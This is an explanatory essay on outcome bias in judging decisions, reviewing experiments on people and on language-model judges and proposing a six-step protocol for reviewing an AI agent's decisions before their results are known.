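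Reviewers can be swayed by a decision's result, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Students, doctors and safety experts have shown it in experiments, often while agreeing that results shouldn't count. Language-model judges have related weaknesses. Warning reviewers about the bias doesn't reliably prevent it, so the best protection is to collect their ratings before they learn the result.

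### When a result is fair evidence

A reviewer is sometimes right to consider the result. Suppose half of a shop's agents are careless, and decisions turn out badly 40% of the time for careless agents and 20% of the time for careful ones. If a reviewer knows only that a decision turned out badly, the chance that a careless agent made it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. But if the reviewer can see which pages the agent opened, what was on them and what it did next, the reviewer doesn't need to guess from the result how careful the agent was.

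Baron and Hershey (1988) built their experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* on this distinction. A result can be a clue to facts that only the decision maker knew. To demonstrate a bias, an experimenter therefore has to tell the reviewers everything the decision maker knew and change only the result. Baron and Hershey also stated the probabilities, because people who know a result tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias could also lower a rating, but it is a different mistake from outcome bias.

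### Five experiments with known odds

In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students gave the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

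The first four experiments all used ratings of this kind:

| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Average rating after good results minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles, −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, −30 to 30 | 2.9 |

The gambles are the cleanest test because they have no hidden facts, such as a patient's medical history, that could explain the result. A man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

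They also reacted to the result of the option he had turned down. When he took the $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So when a fork shows a reviewer how the other branch ended, that result can sway the reviewer too.

Participants showed the bias even when they said results shouldn't count. This suggests they hadn't simply taken a "bad decision" to mean one that ended badly, as it can in everyday speech. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight people in the first experiment whether results ought to count. Seven said no, and those seven still showed the bias. Four people said they had ignored the results, yet each had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey counted ratings only from people who said results shouldn't matter. A good result still raised those ratings. It also raised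 predictions of the physician's future competence, but by only 3.4 points on a scale of 100.

The fifth experiment set the result against the quality of the decision. A student chooses twice between two decks of cards, and a red card wins $20 both for the student and for the participant. One deck is half red and the other has an unknown mix. In one version, the student picks the unknown deck first and then switches. If the first card was red, the unknown deck had become the better bet, so switching was a mistake. If it was black, switching was right. Participants then said how willing they were to let the student choose for them again:

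| Result of both choices | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won, after a mistaken switch | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Lost, after a correct switch | 3 | 12 | 14 |

A shop that gives more authority to whichever agent has had good results lately could make the same mistake.

Baron and Hershey tested whether results sway people's judgments of a decision by drawing attention to the arguments that fit them. A death on the operating table, for example, would make the risk of death seem more important. In their second experiment, participants' ratings of the arguments supported this idea for operations that a physician had chosen, but not for those that the patient had chosen, so it is at most part of the explanation.

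The effect has held up in a much larger sample than the original twenty students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment online with 692 people, following a preregistered plan. Participants rated decisions 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after successes than after failures, depending on the case. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read about the success would rate the decision higher than a random person who read about the failure roughly 71–78% of the time. Among participants who said that reviewers should not consider results, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations, although that estimate is imprecise.

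The original effects were smaller, at 0.21 to 0.53. But the original participants rated both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. In the replication, each person saw only one version, as a reviewer of real decisions does.

### Does expertise help?

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested this with experienced anaesthesiologists, using 21 cases in which something had gone wrong under anaesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a mild, reversible injury became severe and irreversible, or the reverse. The reviewers were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe.

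Seniority may reduce the bias. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, surveyed 181 American doctors and medical students. In some questions, a friend turns down a guaranteed $10 to bet on a coin toss, such as one for $15 or nothing. Overall, 86 of the 181 rated such bets higher after a win, 86 showed no net difference and 9 showed the reverse. On a scale from −12 to 12, where positive scores indicate the bias, students averaged 1.8 and senior physicians 0.6. Liaw and colleagues suggest that experience may teach doctors to separate decisions from results, or may just make them slower to change their minds.

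In the same study's medical scenarios, again 86 people showed the bias, but 43 showed the reverse. These scenarios involved different patients and operations, so some of the differences in ratings probably reflect medical opinion. People who showed more bias on the bets tended to show more on the medical scenarios (a correlation of 0.38), which suggests that some reviewers are more prone to it than others.

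Results also sway safety experts. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three accounts of hospital incidents, each with an investigator's findings. Each account described the same events whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 when there was little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. The number of punitive recommendations they chose rose from 42 to 67.

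Experts in patient safety blamed staff less than the public did. But the share of experts who recommended a punishment still rose from 6 in 41 to 10 in 41 when the patient died, or by about ten percentage points, compared with nine among the public. There were too few experts to tell whether expertise reduced the effect of a death on punishment recommendations.

Some of the outcome's effect on judgments in Lea and colleagues' research is reasonable. Participants thought an investigation was more important after a death, and most hospitals would agree. "Responsibility" is also ambiguous, because people may take it to mean how much punishment someone deserves. Baron and Hershey had raised the same concern about earlier research. A reviewer of an agent should answer a narrower question, such as whether the credit was the best choice given what the agent knew.

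A study of malpractice cases suggests that the wording matters. Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* describes research led by Arthur Hartz at the University of Iowa, in which 219 family physicians read one-page summaries of disputed cases and were asked mainly whether the patient should have seen a specialist. Their answers changed substantially when the patient's symptoms were changed, but hardly at all when the summary changed how badly the patient fared.

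The physicians in that study decided what to do with a patient, whereas Caplan's anaesthesiologists graded a colleague. A result may have less influence on the first task, because deciding what to do focuses attention on the moment of choice. That explanation is plausible but untested, since the studies also differed in their cases and specialists. The Iowa study also had only three altered cases, so it is much weaker evidence against outcome bias than Caplan's 21 pairs are for it.

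### How much do experts agree?

Reviewers still disagree when the result is hidden. In the three closed malpractice cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of the family physicians said they would have made a different referral decision from the doctor in the case. Two physicians picked at random would therefore disagree about half the time in the first case, a third of the time in the second and a fifth of the time in the third. In each case, at least 65% of the physicians disagreed with one of the expert witnesses.

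Most of the physicians assumed their colleagues would do as they did. So one expert's claim that any competent person would have sent the voucher isn't good evidence of what competent people do.

Raw agreement can be misleading when most decisions are fine. If two reviewers each approve 90% of an agent's decisions at random, they will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

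κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 91% of the decisions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

Agreement varies widely between tasks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a human κ of 0.920 for a set of comparisons between two answers, where the best model judge reached 0.753. For answers to technical questions, graded on three levels, the human κ was only 0.562 and the best model reached 0.620. Neither task involved judging a decision made under uncertainty. The reviews by METR's maintainers are closer to that case, but the result is not much more encouraging, since they accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had merged.

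High agreement also can't rule out outcome bias. If every reviewer knows that the customer left, they may all mark the agent down together.

### What sways a model judge

A direct test of model judges would copy the experiments on people by giving a judge the same record twice, once with a good result and once with a bad one, and comparing the ratings. The 2026 experiments described next instead tested whether judges can ignore somebody else's opinion of the work.

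In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that can run code, query databases and open files to check an agent's work. They let each judge reach a verdict on its own, then ran it again with a note, supposedly from a domain expert, that contradicted its verdict. When the judge had been right, the note was false, but it still overturned some correct verdicts for all four judges on all five sets of tasks, and up to 40% in the worst combination. Even a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

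In one case, an agent moved 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the agent because the expert had said some requirements were unmet.

This was the usual pattern for the two Claude judges. In 67–75% of their overturned verdicts, the judge investigated much as before, stated the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. Other models classified these cases, so the percentages depend on those models' judgment. The Claude judges changed their verdicts slightly more often when they took more steps, perhaps because difficult cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

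Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards with one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line telling the judge not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for every criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that audits each failing verdict | 16% | 29% |

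The last column is there because the note was right whenever the judge had been wrong. The one-line instruction saves 13 of every 100 correct verdicts but loses 18 corrections for every 100 wrong verdicts. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the instruction is worth adding when the judge is right without help more than 18 / (13 + 18), or 58%, of the time. Leaving the note out would be simpler.

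A bare number can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a line giving an earlier score. The earlier score was random and always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped by 0.71 points on average, which reduced the share of texts it accepted by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B dropped by only 0.03. The added text also said the work was a revision, so the number may not account for the whole shift.

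Kapetanovic and colleagues then used real messages that people had labelled for compliance with a company's rules. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of another classifier's mistakes when it saw no earlier label, and 11.3% when it saw the classifier's mistaken label. In a separate set of messages, seeing a wrong label led GPT-4.1 to change 17 of its 167 correct answers to match that label.

Telling the model to disregard earlier labels prevented the loss of accuracy on those messages. The same kind of warning didn't help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary, where the drop was 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. A warning that works for one task may not work for another.

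These experiments don't measure outcome bias, because a revealed result, unlike a false note or a random score, is true and sometimes relevant. But they do show that a judge's verdict can depart from the evidence even when the judge has access to it. That is a good reason to run the direct test for outcome bias before trusting a judge that can see the result.

### Why more judges may not help

If five judges are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But judges that find the same cases difficult, or fall for the same tricks, make the same mistakes.

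Yang and colleagues measured this by asking the same model for several votes on each comparison. The correlation between the votes' errors, ρ, was 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for the MiniMax models on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. They then predicted the accuracy of the majority from a formula that lets the chance of a correct vote vary from case to case:

q ~ Beta(*ps*, (1 − *p*)*s*), with *s* = 1/ρ − 1

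Here *p* is a single judge's average accuracy and *q* is its chance of being right on a particular case. With *p* = 75% and ρ = 0.7, the majority vote of five judges is right about 76% of the time, so four extra judges add only about one percentage point. The formula's predictions were typically off by less than one point, while predictions that assumed independent votes were off by 8 to 9 points.

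Using the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. This is a poor illustration of what juries could do, because the model is wrong more often than right, and the majority of five independent votes at that accuracy would be right only about 43% of the time. Juries of different models also did less well than they would have if their votes were independent, so using different models doesn't solve the problem on its own.

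Changing the order of the answers is an easy way to find another weakness. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the better judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. Any reviewer who compares the agent's choice with an alternative should sometimes see the alternative first.

### Judging an action before it runs

The surest way to keep a result from swaying a reviewer is to have the reviewer judge the decision before the result exists. *Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to do this for agents that search the web, use a command line or write software. The model receives the task, the agent's actions and observations so far, and the action the agent proposes, but not what that action leads to. It classifies the action as critical (needed for the solution), exploratory (a sensible way to reduce uncertainty) or noisy (unlikely to help).

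The exploratory label protects actions that were worth trying but found nothing. If an agent opens the order history and finds nothing useful, a reviewer who knows this may call the lookup a waste of time, even though it could have been the best available step when the agent chose it.

Sun and colleagues tested the model on 3,000 decisions. They scored it by macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels, so a judge can't do well by always giving the most common one. The model scored 70.5% overall and did worst on web searches, at 60.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general-purpose model they tried, scored 59.9% overall.

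Even when the judge can't see the result, its training labels can still reflect it. Another model produced those labels after reading whole runs, including what happened after each decision, and it read only runs that had succeeded. Suppose an untested shortcut makes a run succeed 30% of the time and fail 70% of the time. The labeller never sees the failed runs, so the shortcut can look like a good move in every example. Sun and colleagues discarded explanations that used later information, but the failed runs are still missing from the training data.

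The judgments were useful all the same. In the main experiment, the trained model replaced any action it had called noisy, along with the reasoning behind it. Sun and colleagues compared this with several other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Web search | Command line | Writing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 40.9 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| Trained model only gives the agent a hint | 41.8 | 39.3 | 43.2 |
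| Trained model replaces actions at random, equally often | 44.1 | 40.8 | 43.9 |
| Trained model replaces the actions it calls noisy | 48.1 | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| Agent judges and revises its own actions | 39.3 | 30.7 | 44.4 |

Using the labels to choose which actions to replace added 4.0 to 7.5 points more than replacing the same share at random, so the labels contained information about the decisions. Hints from the same trained model hardly raised success, and an agent that acted as its own judge did worse on two of the three benchmarks. Good judgment of a decision doesn't necessarily help the agent that receives it make better decisions.

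### Scoring the process and the result separately

Grading each step as well as the final answer is well studied in mathematics. An outcome verifier is a model trained on whether a solution's final answer is right, while a process verifier is trained on labels for each step. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had each kind pick the best of 1,860 attempts at every problem in a test. The process verifier's picks were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome verifier's. One weakness of outcome labels is that they reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

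A step in a proof is valid or invalid whatever comes later, so it is easier to grade than a decision about a $40 credit. But scoring the process separately from the result is just as useful for the credit. Suppose one agent reads the order history and makes the best bet, but the customer leaves. Another agent guesses, and the customer stays. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the first agent gets 1 for process and 0 for result, and the second gets 0 and 1. An evaluator who averages the two scores gives both agents 0.5 and can't tell which one made the better decision.

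Process scores need their own standard, usually a rubric. With a good rubric for the credit, reviewers might check whether the agent opened the tracking page, considered the voucher and stayed within its authority. A criterion such as "the customer was satisfied" makes the score depend on the result again. Adding up the criteria also requires weights, which set each criterion's relative value as prices would.

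Rubrics don't stop a judge from being swayed, either. Brown and colleagues tried a checklist that required evidence for every criterion, but it prevented hardly any of the overturned verdicts. When Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 analyse a summary criterion by criterion before scoring it, the effect of the earlier score grew from 0.43 points to 0.63. They tried this on only one summary, so the result doesn't show that detailed rubrics make judges easier to sway in general.

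Reviewers should also be able to say that the agent found a better option than any the rubric's author foresaw, and explain why.

### A review protocol

An evaluator can combine these lessons in six steps. The evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

1. **Freeze the information at the time.** Cut the record off just before the agent acts, and add anything it could have looked up, such as the order history. Remove the customer's later replies and any label that gives away the ending, such as "escalated complaint". The choice of cases can give it away too. If a shop reviews only decisions that led to complaints, every reviewer knows that things went badly, so it should mix in decisions picked at random. The case for this step is strong, because a reviewer can't be swayed by a result that they don't know and can't guess, and the experiments with swapped results show how large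 the effect can be.

2. **List the alternatives.** For the late parcel, these are no gesture, the voucher and the credit, with the best available estimates of what each costs and how many customers it keeps. Ask reviewers which they would choose before showing them what the agent did. The malpractice study gives some indirect support for asking the question this way, but nobody in the experiments described here tested the list by itself.

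3. **Rate the decision before revealing the result.** Each reviewer should record a rating, a reason and a degree of confidence, without seeing anyone else's. The experiments with false notes and earlier scores support keeping model judges apart. A reminder that results shouldn't count is no substitute, since people who already believed this still showed the bias.

4. **Reveal the result and ask again.** Keep both ratings. A reviewer may change the first one only by naming something the result brought to light about what the agent knew or could have known, for example that it had misread a date. There is little direct evidence for this step, although Baron and Hershey's participants often repeated ratings they remembered, which suggests that a recorded first answer holds people to it.

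5. **Insert control cases.** Show some reviewers a decision with a good result and others the same decision with a bad one, and compare their ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about

   *n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*²

   ratings from different people. For *d* = 0.77, the low end of what Aiyer and colleagues found, that is 27 per group. For *d* = 0.3 it is 175. The same test works on a model judge if the evaluator uses many different decisions, since repeated runs on one decision show only how the judge treats that decision. It also helps to include good bets that lost and bad bets that won. Controls of this kind have the most evidence behind them, because they are how researchers found the bias in the first place.

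6. **Measure agreement.** Report κ along with the raw percentage, and for model judges check on the control cases whether they make the same mistakes. The jury experiments support this step directly. Then read the disagreements before averaging them away. Reviewers who agree about the odds may still disagree about what a customer is worth, and a third reviewer's vote can't settle that for the shop.
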